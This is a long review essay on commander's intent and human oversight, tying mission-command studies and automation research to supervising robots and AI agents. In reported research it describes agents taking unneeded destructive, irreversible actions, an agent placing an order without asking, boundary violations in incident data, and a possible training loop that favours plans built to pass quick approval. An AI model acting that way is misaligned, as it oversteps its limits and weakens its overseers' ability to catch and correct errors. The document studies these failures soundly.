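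Commanders can also tighten or loosen control from one phase to the next. A detailed timetable suits an air assault's landing but would waste the many chances for initiative in a pursuit. Other factors for a commander to weigh include legal or ethical ambiguity, the unit's training, and the level of trust.

### Shattuck's experiment

Lawrence Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, measured how often subordinates acted as their commander intended once the plan had failed. Holder (2017) used Shattuck's results in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* to work out what soldiers would need to tell a robot.

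Four active-duty battalions took part (two tank, one mechanized infantry and one ground cavalry). The battalion commanders knew the research was about intent, but their 16 company commanders thought it was an exercise in writing orders. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, based on a real training scenario, to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. The battalion had a week to write its own order based on this one, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders, and then briefed their plans back to the battalion commander.

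An investigator read both sets of orders and wrote two surprise reports for each battalion. In one, something prevented the companies from carrying out their specific task, though they could still serve the battalion's larger purpose. In the other, they had finished their task easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent gave enough information to respond to either. Each battalion commander explained what he expected the companies to do, and the company commanders separately said what they would do. The battalion commander then judged whether their answers matched his intent.

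The study covered 32 episodes, two reports for each of 16 company commanders. The battalion commanders counted 17 of the episodes (53%) as matches, but Shattuck looked more closely and found that six of those were not.

| What happened | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The battalion commander saw no match | 15 |
| The company commander misread the information and picked the expected action by coincidence | 3 |
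| The battalion commander saw a match, but the action was substantially different | 3 |
| The company commander understood the intent and acted on it | 11 |

That leaves 11 out of 32, or 34%.

The six false matches matter most for correction. In the three coincidental ones, the company commander had made an error that his action didn't reveal. A battalion commander who watched only the company's actions would have concluded that all was well, and the error might have appeared in the next decision instead. In the other three, the battalion commander had written the intent and was best placed to notice a misreading, but he accepted an answer that differed substantially from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

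All of this happened after the companies had briefed their plans back. The results don't show that backbriefs are useless, because Shattuck had no comparison group that went without one and the surprises were meant to fall outside the plans. But they do show a gap in what a backbrief can test. A commander who hears a plan learns how the subordinate will act if things go roughly as expected, when nobody needs the intent statement. The backbrief may never cover how the subordinate would apply the intent to a blocked road or an early success.

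The study is small, and the 34% could easily be off. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 52%, and they weren't independent, because one badly written intent could spoil eight of them. How long a company commander had served under his battalion commander, from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference, but 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The closer look only removed false matches from the total, though some of the 15 mismatches may have been good responses, or better ones than the battalion commander had in mind. Company commanders might also have done much better if they could have discussed their answers with their battalion commander first.

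Shattuck also did not test companies that had only a detailed list of steps. Such a list would have contained nothing about either surprise, so those companies might have matched even less often. His result is a reason to expect misreadings under a goal command, but not a reason to go back to waypoints.

### Where the misreadings came from

The company commanders who matched the intent tended to begin by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They went back to the battalion's order, including the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally didn't refer to the statement.

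They failed for different reasons. One decided to reposition his company without enough time to complete the move, so the enemy would have attacked its flank on the way. This is a route error, and better knowledge of tactics would have prevented it. Some overlooked reports about the enemy that they already had. A few refused to act until they knew more. Others kept to their assigned task even though something had happened next to them that endangered the whole operation, in effect treating a goal command as a list of waypoints. In some cases the two commanders used a doctrinal term such as "delay" to mean different things. This is purely an interpretation error, since both would have agreed on the wording of the order. Rewriting the intent would have helped with the mismatched terms but probably not with the company that had no time to move.

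Statements of intent are often poor. Holder cites 97 that the psychologist Gary Klein collected, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Many didn't follow the Army's own guidance. One brigade commander at the National Training Center in California was proud of his clear statements, but the one he wrote there mostly told each unit how to fight, so any unit that had to change its method would have failed to meet the intent. When a battalion commander later asked him what the battalion's mission was, the brigade commander replied irritably that it should take care of one particular thing, because another task force couldn't get through otherwise. This reply was arguably a much better statement of intent than the written one because it gave the priority and the reason.

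An experiment by Winner and colleagues, also in Holder's review, supports this. They compared statements of intent that prescribed courses of action with statements that ranked priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing one. People who received the priorities interpreted the intent more consistently and adapted better. The nurse with the blood samples could likewise tell the robot that keeping out of patient areas matters more than speed, which would rule out the short cut through the isolation ward without choosing a route.

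Shattuck proposed that units repeat his exercise as training. The executive officer (the second in command) writes three to five surprise reports. The commander and each subordinate reason aloud about them separately, on video, and then watch the recordings together. This would reveal a disagreement about "delay" before it caused harm. The four battalion commanders found their session worthwhile, but Shattuck didn't test whether it made later responses match more often. *Command Intent* (Stouffer and Farley, 2008), a collection of research from several countries, still listed some basic questions as unanswered, including how commanders can know whether others have interpreted their intent correctly.

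### Sinai, 1956

Subordinates can also understand the goal and still fail together. Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli army in the 1956 Sinai campaign, said he could give a unit its orders by pointing at the Suez Canal on a map. He would show the commander the target and the axis of advance, forbid him to ask for more men, arms or vehicles during the fighting, and tell him to reach the canal within 48 hours and keep reporting his progress.

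Once, a brigade stood and watched while two others fought to capture an objective. Dayan later wrote that, with so much improvisation and no strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure" was limitless.

This could happen even if the brigades understood their goals. Dayan had asked for progress reports, so he had some means of noticing trouble, but he had little means of correcting it because he had already handed out all the forces he could spare and his orders made no arrangement for the brigades to help each other. Ryan's *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 U.S. Army monograph, takes up the management writer Peter Senge's point that energetic, committed people making local decisions won't necessarily make wise ones, because they can't see how their actions affect others. For Ryan, initiative requires subordinates who are willing and able to use it, the authority to do so, and information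 that gives their actions a useful direction. Dayan's brigades had plenty of authority but seem to have lacked information about when another brigade's fight should take priority over their own advance.

### The Ardennes, 1940

The German army of 1940 was famous for mission command, but it controlled its march through the Ardennes tightly. Ewald von Kleist's armoured group had to move about 41,000 vehicles through wooded hills on four routes before it could cross the river Meuse. A unit that took the wrong road could hold up everyone behind it.

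In his memoir, *Panzer Leader*, Heinz Guderian, one of Kleist's corps commanders, gives his side of what followed. During the first night, Kleist ordered him to turn one of his three divisions south to meet French cavalry that was supposedly approaching. Guderian objected that this would take away a third of his force and endanger the crossing. He moved the division to a parallel road farther north and kept it going west. Kleist's headquarters eventually agreed, and the cavalry never appeared.

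Guderian judged the threat better, and the purpose of the operation supported his position. His remedy still carried a risk he was badly placed to assess, because a division that changes its route on such crowded roads can get in the way of another. The U.S. Army would now prescribe tighter control for this sort of movement.

The two men clashed again after the crossing. On 15 May Kleist ordered a halt. Guderian argued until he got another 24 hours and used them to drive far to the west. On 17 May Kleist accused him of disobedience, Guderian asked to be relieved of command, and Kleist accepted. Their superiors sent another general, Wilhelm List, who reinstated Guderian the same day. List told him that the halt would stand, but that he could carry out a "reconnaissance in force" provided his headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian left the headquarters in place and advanced with a forward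 command post. He had a telephone wire laid between the two so that the high command's radio monitors couldn't overhear his orders.

Kleist failed to correct Guderian, though the episode is easy to treat as a triumph of initiative because Guderian's tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May. Kleist had noticed an exposed flank, which he considered an error, and had decided what to change, but he couldn't get the change to take effect. Restating the goal wouldn't have settled the matter, because both men wanted to defeat France and disagreed about how much risk was worth taking. The compromise limited where the headquarters could be, and Guderian kept to it while doing roughly what the halt was meant to prevent. Then he cut off the channel through which his superiors might have found out. He did all this in good faith, if we believe his memoir, which is hardly a neutral source.

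### Giving intent to machines

The U.S. Army now has a practical reason to ask whether any of this carries over to machines. A memo of 1 October 2026 directs it to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, Scanlon (2026) reports in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The Army says mission command works only with competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, and machines raise different problems for each.

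Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, makes the most direct case for applying mission command to AI. He argues that the American military should treat AI agents as subordinates, place them under human commanders, qualify them on real missions and give them intent. He cites task results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as evidence of their competence. In 2023, models succeeded about half the time on tasks that took a human expert four minutes. They now succeed at the same rate on tasks that take an expert more than 16 hours. An article in Military Strategy Magazine cites an Army War College experiment in which language models proved unreliable at calculation, geographical reasoning and long-term memory, but objections of this kind quickly become outdated.

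METR also found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A battalion commander who has seen a captain run a difficult river crossing can assume that the captain can read a map, but an agent's success on a hard task is weaker evidence that it can do an easy one. Nichols sensibly concludes that commanders should qualify agents task by task. However, intent is meant to cover situations that nobody listed in advance, and commanders have no task results to consult for those.

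Trust is a problem even among people. An article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reviewed 52 student projects and found that bureaucratic routines in peacetime got in the way of mission command. In the Army's account, soldiers take the initiative because they trust their commander to support them if an honest decision turns out badly, and commanders give more freedom to people whose judgement they have seen. Nichols accepts that one part of this doesn't transfer to agents. An officer who takes a post becomes answerable for what he or she does in it, and an agent doesn't, so Nichols wants the human commander to own every authority and risk.

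Formally, this changes little, because the commander was already solely responsible for the outcome. But a lieutenant who knows he will have to explain himself has a reason to hesitate before taking a shortcut. With an agent, that restraint has to come from its training or from built-in limits. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, also warn that agentic systems change how people exercise authority and maintain accountability, and they want the Pentagon to consider this before adopting commercial systems.

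Nichols would build trust by watching how agents perform when cut off from command. His own experience comes from running dozens of agents in his basement as a hobby. They look for underpriced computer hardware within the intent he has given them, even when he can't be reached. He found them "imperfect and occasionally strange". The hobby is a good way to learn how to phrase intent, but the most he can lose from a misreading is some money and hardware.

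The usual advice for building shared understanding is to tell the agent more. *first contact (2026)*, a blog post by a former British Army intelligence soldier, recommends giving agents the end state, the available assets and the constraints, and letting them work out the approach. Shattuck's officers had all three, along with two weeks of planning and a shared professional language. Holder concluded that since an intent statement alone wasn't enough for officers with a common training, it won't be enough for a robot either. How much background the robot needs, and when to provide it, is an open question.

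Shattuck could put two surprises to each company commander, whereas a developer can put thousands to a software agent, rewrite the statement of intent and run them all again. Because every copy of the agent would start from the same training, the developer would learn something about all of them. The test would still cover only the surprises its designers thought of, and they would have to repeat it for each new version of the model. But it would show how the agent extends the intent beyond the plan, which a backbrief tends to miss.

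The tie-break in favour of action suits most civilian work poorly. Armies adopted it because hesitation in battle can do more harm than a mistake. When Fowler's agent reached the order button, it could have checked with him in a minute or two, but it went ahead without asking, which cost him $31.43. Someone who gives an office agent the rules of disciplined initiative should probably reverse this one, at least for steps that are hard to undo.

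Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, argues that future wars won't leave time for such caution. Once AI can match people at every cognitive task, he expects it to control the decisive early battles entirely, and he expects any military that keeps humans in the loop, or even supervising from outside it, to lose. He concludes that officers will need to understand war more deeply than ever. If he is right, the correction window will close before a person can act, and commanders will influence the battle only through what they settled beforehand. Misread intent would then be far more dangerous, because the force would act on it too fast for anyone to stop. Shattuck's battalion commanders accepted three wrong answers even when they had the chance to examine them, whereas the commanders Lacey describes wouldn't see the answers until afterwards. His argument assumes the opening phase of a major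 war in which both sides have such AI, so it gives no reason to remove the stop button from a courier robot.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose a more modest role for AI. It would condense field reports for senior commanders and distil guidance for front-line personnel, who would keep their freedom to decide. Humans would still interpret the intent, but the AI would influence what commanders and front-line personnel knew about each other.

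Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) worry about that influence in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*. They argue that commanders develop intuition through practice, and that AI erodes it through automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output instead of judging it. They also warn that when everyone relies on the same models, fewer people think differently enough to recognise what the models miss. They base their argument on Clausewitz's theory of command, not on an experiment. If they are right, the backbrief would be especially weakened, because a commander who checks an agent's plan with the help of the same model that wrote it may well conclude that the plan is sound even when it isn't.

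## Why an operator who is not steering notices errors late

A nurse who steers a courier robot with a joystick learns about the robot as she drives it. If it starts to pull left, she has to push right to keep it straight, so she will probably notice the pull within a few metres. If she gives it a destination, the robot corrects the pull itself, and she only sees it driving straight. A goal command already leaves her with less to check the robot against, and giving up the steering also makes her worse at judging what she sees.

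People who supervise an automated system tend to notice its failures later, and take over less well, than people who have been running it themselves. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

### From less steering to less skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how this happens in process plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Usually, people are left to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

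People who act less soon know less about the current state of the system. An operator who runs a plant by hand remembers its readings along with the predictions and decisions he or she has made about what it will do next, and these take time to build up. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching and has to act at once doesn't have that time to prepare.

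Operators also notice errors later partly because their attention fades. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The automation can also hide the early signs of its own failure. Suppose one of the courier robot's wheels is seizing up, and driving straight takes another 1% of the available steering every two seconds (the numbers are invented). The automation keeps the robot straight for 200 seconds, then the steering runs out and the robot veers off. Someone with a joystick would be holding it halfway over after 100 seconds and would know something was wrong. Bainbridge says that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure like this, and she wanted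 automatic systems to fail obviously. Setting waypoints doesn't help the operator notice, because the robot stays on its line until the steering runs out. So operators lose some correction ability in the move from joystick to waypoints, before anyone gives the robot a goal.

Taking over is harder after watching for a long time. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Operators who haven't controlled the process for a while start to control it like inexperienced ones. They may not be able to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from their own last correction. They also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

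Operators lose the skill itself most slowly, but they need to use it regularly to keep it. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her time depended on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift, or the operators would switch the process back to manual.

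Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and her knowledge of control rooms. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of it experimentally in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, and then made it fail. The people who were slower to decide after the failure had lower situation awareness, meaning they knew less about what was happening and what was likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this lower awareness was the shift from active to passive processing of information. The amount of control people kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. This suggests that telling supervisors to pay attention won't fully make up for having nothing to decide.

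### More automation and harder falls

*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises and defends a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that compared several degrees of automation (DOA) in the same task. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation improves results while it works and makes them worse when it fails.

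For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means the outcome rose with each increase in automation, and −1 means it fell with each increase.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
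| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine operation is fairly clear. The cost after a failure is less consistent, and because the method uses only rankings, it can't measure the size of either effect. All but four of the experiments used students as participants.

The researchers divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The result most relevant to goal commands comes from their separate analysis of six experiments, which compared automation that only informed people with automation that also chose actions for them. Here the correlation with performance after a takeover was −0.90. Moving to goal commands is much the same change, because the robot then chooses the steps. But the figure seems to rest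 on only two of the six experiments, since people didn't have to take over in the others. A robot with waypoints also differs from automation that only informs people, because it already carries out actions that someone else has chosen.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among expert crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. They had already argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple tasks may not carry over. The crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support, and had to deal with a valve that failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and they scored higher on the researchers' measure of situation awareness. Jamieson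 and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

In the same issue, Wickens and colleagues objected that the automation had never failed. The valve was part of the plant, and the computer support kept working throughout. They also noted that the study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The awareness test asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that without knowing what the readings were. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble with more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that a failure to find an effect is still informative, and that they suspected the effect was trivially small outside the laboratory.

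The objection about the valve matters most for robots and agents. If the covered walkway floods, the courier robot is working properly but conditions have changed, much as they did for the nuclear crews. Their results give some reason to think that a supervisor with good automation can cope with such changes. If the robot heads for the wrong laboratory, the automation is at fault, and the experiment doesn't cover that case.

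The laboratory experiments may understate the problem in one respect, because most of them present several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so a supervisor whose robot fails twice a year may do worse than the students did.

### When to rescue a robot

Late intervention can also be a good decision. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring tunnels by itself. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics or AI, and five were experienced. Each person saw four recorded runs and could step in once per run by placing waypoints. Stepping in ended the run, and the researchers then simulated what the robot would have done with those waypoints.

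Novices stepped in significantly earlier than more experienced people, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping or getting close to a wall. The more experienced people waited until nearer the point where the researchers had designed the robot to fail, because they knew that it sometimes freed itself. One experienced operator still thought afterwards that more patience might have been better.

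Most people placed their waypoints close to the robot, whatever their experience, but experienced operators pointed it away from the trouble. The others often misaligned their waypoints and caused detours. In the first run, novices and people with intermediate experience sent the robot into a narrow tunnel without recognising the danger.

The robot covered more ground after help from the experienced and intermediate groups than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference on average, and some novices made things worse. Yet the novices were about as confident as the experienced operators, rating their interventions 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8. The intermediate group rated theirs 4.2. Only 19 of the 27 people answered this question.

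The third run is the closest to a route error. The robot did well until near the end, when it reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't. Only a few people recognised and corrected this, and on average the robot did better alone than with help. The design exaggerates their failure, however, because stepping in ended the run, so anyone who had done so earlier never saw the junction. The run still shows that people were looking for visible execution errors, such as a stuck robot, and could miss a route error because a robot driving steadily down the wrong tunnel looks fine.

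The comparison between groups is tentative because only five operators were experienced. The statistical tests also treat the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four, so the differences are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. But the study shows why reaction time is a poor measure of supervision. The novices reacted quickly, but they used up their only intervention on problems the robot might have solved.

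### Code that passed its checks

Bainbridge pointed out that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer decides faster and takes more into account than the person can. The person can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people make that judgment with a coding agent.

Thirty-six people each received six short programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code for two tasks, code with a silent defect for two, and code that visibly failed for the other two. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their work, and were warned in the instructions that these covered only basic functionality. The code with silent defects passed the checks, but the code with visible failures did not, and a comment explained the problem.

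People readily recognised the visible failures. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The researchers traced how far each person got:

| What happened | Silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and didn't recognise it | 5 |
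| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

Few of these misses came from laziness, since people went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks. Mostly, people didn't know what to check. In one task, the agent's code for working out a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example that came with the task might not reveal the error, and a test with a cancelled charge would not. Someone had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. A programmer who had written the function would at least have had to decide how to handle refunds.

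People's confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the task where they caught the defect.

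The researchers also recorded people's eye movements with smart glasses. Neither gaze nor heart and breathing measurements were a reliable sign of good checking. People who fixed a defect made fewer fixations a minute than people who did not (147 against 167), but among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, the difference went the other way.

Time on task distinguished the two outcomes better. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent a larger share of that time without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Some of the extra minutes must have gone into fixing the defect, though, so a supervisor can't expect to find one just by taking five more minutes.

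A visible failure may make people more careful, but apparently not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, people supervising a good agent may often have stopped being more careful by the time the next silent defect appears, because most tasks after a failure will go well.

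Programmers also overlook mistakes in code they write themselves, and the study has no group that worked without an agent, so it can't show that delegation caused the misses. The 39% also depends heavily on the defects the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The tasks were a laboratory exercise, and one participant admitted checking less than they would have for serious work.

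### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and take it further. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents wears away the abilities that supervision requires.

The argument starts with overload. The user of an agent has to get a job done while judging the agent's plans, tools and actions, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. People cope by taking shortcuts and approving prompts out of habit. They then get less practice at the underlying work, become less able to judge it, and depend more on the shortcuts.

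The best-supported part of the explanation is that operators take shortcuts when checking an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A participant in the silent-defect experiment likewise described running the checks and assuming, when they passed, that the solution was right.

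The evidence for fading ability is less direct. It includes an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, surveys on critical thinking, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of it concerns people who used AI as an assistant. To show that oversight itself weakens this ability, researchers would need to follow people for months as they supervise agents and test whether they catch fewer errors than before.

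The results of Dissanayake and colleagues partly support the argument and partly count against it. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so if working with agents erodes programming skill, detection should suffer. But people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than people who rarely did. The study measured 36 people at a single point in time, so it can't rule out a slow decline, but it gives no sign of one.

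The participants also got better at oversight during the experiment. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first three tasks. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had done, and in the second round they fixed 51%. They didn't check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the improvement may be due to ordinary practice, but it still suggests that the slogan is too broad. People can apparently learn from overseeing an agent if they find out what they missed, though at work they often won't find out.

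Mitchell and colleagues then infer a feedback loop. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they may judge agents partly by how often users approve of their work. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well, and developers count that approval as success, training will favour confident, easily skimmed plans, which supervisors will then examine even less. Mitchell and colleagues call this loop "potential" and give no example of it happening in training. It is plausible, since people tend to prefer and trust models that agree with them. Its strength would depend on whether developers check approvals against something else, such as whether the code worked, as Mitchell and colleagues want them to.

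They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions. This is a good answer when the action is a purchase or a deletion, but it is weaker when the agent only drafts code that the user can test before using it. Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. They reply that people need the same weakened abilities to use them.

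They propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them, as airports do with baggage screeners. Bainbridge had advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling supervisors about each planted error straight afterwards might prevent this loss of trust and give them the feedback they usually lack. But if alertness does fade after one correct task, the planted errors would have to be frequent.

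### What operators do with the attention they save

An operator who doesn't have to steer could use the time to look for larger problems. A nurse steering a robot around trolleys may never think about the time. If she has given it a destination instead, she can see that it is ten to six and phone the laboratory to ask an analyst to stay. She would then have caught a specification error she could never have found by watching the robot's movements.

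Some experiments support this. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) found that people in a simulated control task had a lower workload and better situation awareness when the computer chose between the options. But they recovered less well from a failure if the computer had also been carrying out the actions. A goal command hands both the choice and the actions to the computer. Among the 11 experiments on awareness in the meta-analysis, awareness rose with more automation in only two, including this one, fell in five and didn't change in four.

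People who don't have to steer often turn their attention to something else. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One watched YouTube while a coding agent worked, and another did other things and returned only to look at the result. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on drivers as mixed, but some studies found that people looked away from the road much more when the car did part of the driving.

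Operators often delegate to save attention, so looking away can be reasonable. But if they use the time saved on steering to run more robots, they have none of it left to check whether the goals are right.

Attention helps only if the operator also has some idea of what to look for. The people supervising the tunnel robot had nothing else to do, and they mostly watched for walls and for the robot stalling. The programmers had the full list of requirements but still tended to check in general ways. The goal was sound in both experiments, so they don't show whether a person with time to spare would notice that a robot or an agent was following its instructions exactly but had been given the wrong goal.

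## How long a mistake stays correctable

For a correction to come in time, noticing the error, deciding what to do, transmitting a new command and halting the robot or agent must together take less time than the correction window, *d*:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{transmit}} + t_{\text{halt}} < d$$

Both sides start counting when someone could first notice the error.

Goal commands mainly lengthen the time it takes to notice a mistake. An alarm can continuously monitor a courier robot's distance from its waypoints, but a nurse who has given the robot a goal has to check on it herself, and she will probably check less often because she delegated the task to do something else. The first sign of a mistake may also come late, because nobody can notice it while the routes to the right and wrong laboratories coincide, and the samples keep ageing in the meantime. Strictly,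 this delay shortens the window for correction rather than lengthening the time to notice, but the nurse loses the same amount of time either way.

Fast execution also gives operators less time to correct a mistake, because the harm happens sooner. A courier robot that takes a wrong turn needs several minutes to reach the wrong building, whereas an agent can delete a folder with one command.

### An invoice held for ten minutes

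Suppose an office worker tells an agent to bill the month's customers, and the mail system holds each message for ten minutes before sending it (all the numbers here are invented). She checks the outbox every *T* = 45 minutes. When she looks at a wrong invoice, she notices the mistake with probability *q* = 0.5. Deciding, sending the command and halting take *r* = 1 minute in total.

She can stop a wrong invoice only if she looks within the first nine of its ten minutes. If the agent can make a mistake at any moment between two looks, the chance of that is 9/45, or 20%, and she then misses half of what she sees. In general, as long as *d* − *r* is between zero and *T*,

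$$P(\text{caught}) = q\,\frac{d-r}{T}$$

which here comes to 10%. The other 90% of the wrong invoices go out.

| What changes | Wrong invoices caught |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| She can stop a message instantly | 11% |
| She notices every wrong invoice she looks at | 20% |
| The mail system holds messages for 20 minutes | 21% |
| She looks every 15 minutes | 30% |
| The mail system holds messages for 46 minutes | 50% |

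A faster stop button barely helps, because she spends most of the time not looking. Speed matters much more when the window is short. If the mail system held messages for only 90 seconds, an instant stop would triple the share she catches, though only from 0.6% to 1.7%. With the current button, she would catch nothing if the hold were under a minute, however carefully she looked.

With a hold of 46 minutes she can check every invoice once, and with 91 minutes she can check it twice. If each check independently had a 50% chance of catching an error, two checks would catch 75% of the errors and three would catch 87.5%. But she may miss the same half every time. If she doesn't know that some customers have a discount, she will overlook a missing discount on every check, and the total will stay at 50%. A colleague who knows about the discounts would then help more than a third check. The programmers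 who missed the silent defects in an agent's code had a similar problem.

Some operators have to go a very long time between looks. Senft and colleagues give the example of Mars rovers, which receive a program for a whole day's activities. Their own system, Drawing Board, lets a person send a remote robot arm a short series of actions, such as opening a drawer and emptying it, and then look at the result before planning the next series. This shortens *T* without making the person steer, but requires more frequent attention.

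### Whether the agent notices first

An agent that caught its own mistakes could make up for an operator who rarely checks its work. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and language models then judged whether the agent ever acknowledged it.

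In 38.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never noticed the first one. When it did notice, an error message had usually prompted it. Without an error message, it caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. The agent failed the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. An operator who checked only at the end would often have seen nothing odd, because 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that was correct in itself.

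Feedback from the task strongly affected whether agents recovered from a mistake. The software agents overlooked their mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because a failing test alerted them to it. The computer-use agents usually noticed their mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks, because they had much less feedback to guide a repair. Automated tests therefore act like very frequent checks by an operator, but only for errors that someone has written a test for.

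A second model could also watch every step. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models the full record of a run and asked them to find the first mistake. The best picked the exact step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. A small model the researchers trained for this task did better. The test is strict, since a monitor that raises the alarm one step late may still be in time. Newer models may also do better. But constant monitoring has limited value when *q* is low.

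The researchers also found 65 unsafe actions, most of which destroyed files, data or databases. None were needed for the task, 75% were irreversible, and some came from runs that counted as successes. A simple search for suspicious commands missed 77% of the unsafe actions.

### 695 reported incidents

Wang and colleagues drew their 695 incidents from 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database. They selected candidates by the names of 98 agent products, the label "agentic", and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 incidents and excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual harm or no breakdown between an agent and a person.

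They then checked a random 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. If that share holds for all 2,775 such records, they missed roughly 230 incidents, about a quarter of the total. None of the 23 needed a new category.

Two of the researchers developed the categories from 200 of the incidents and revised them more than sixteen times. They then coded 139 incidents separately to test the result. Their agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the types of failure and 0.95 for the level of autonomy. Autonomy is low when a person took part in each of the system's contributions, and high when the agent led the work while people only delegated, approved or observed. An incident could involve several types of failure.

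| Type of failure | Low autonomy (453 incidents) | High autonomy (242 incidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | 170 | 91 |
| Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 |
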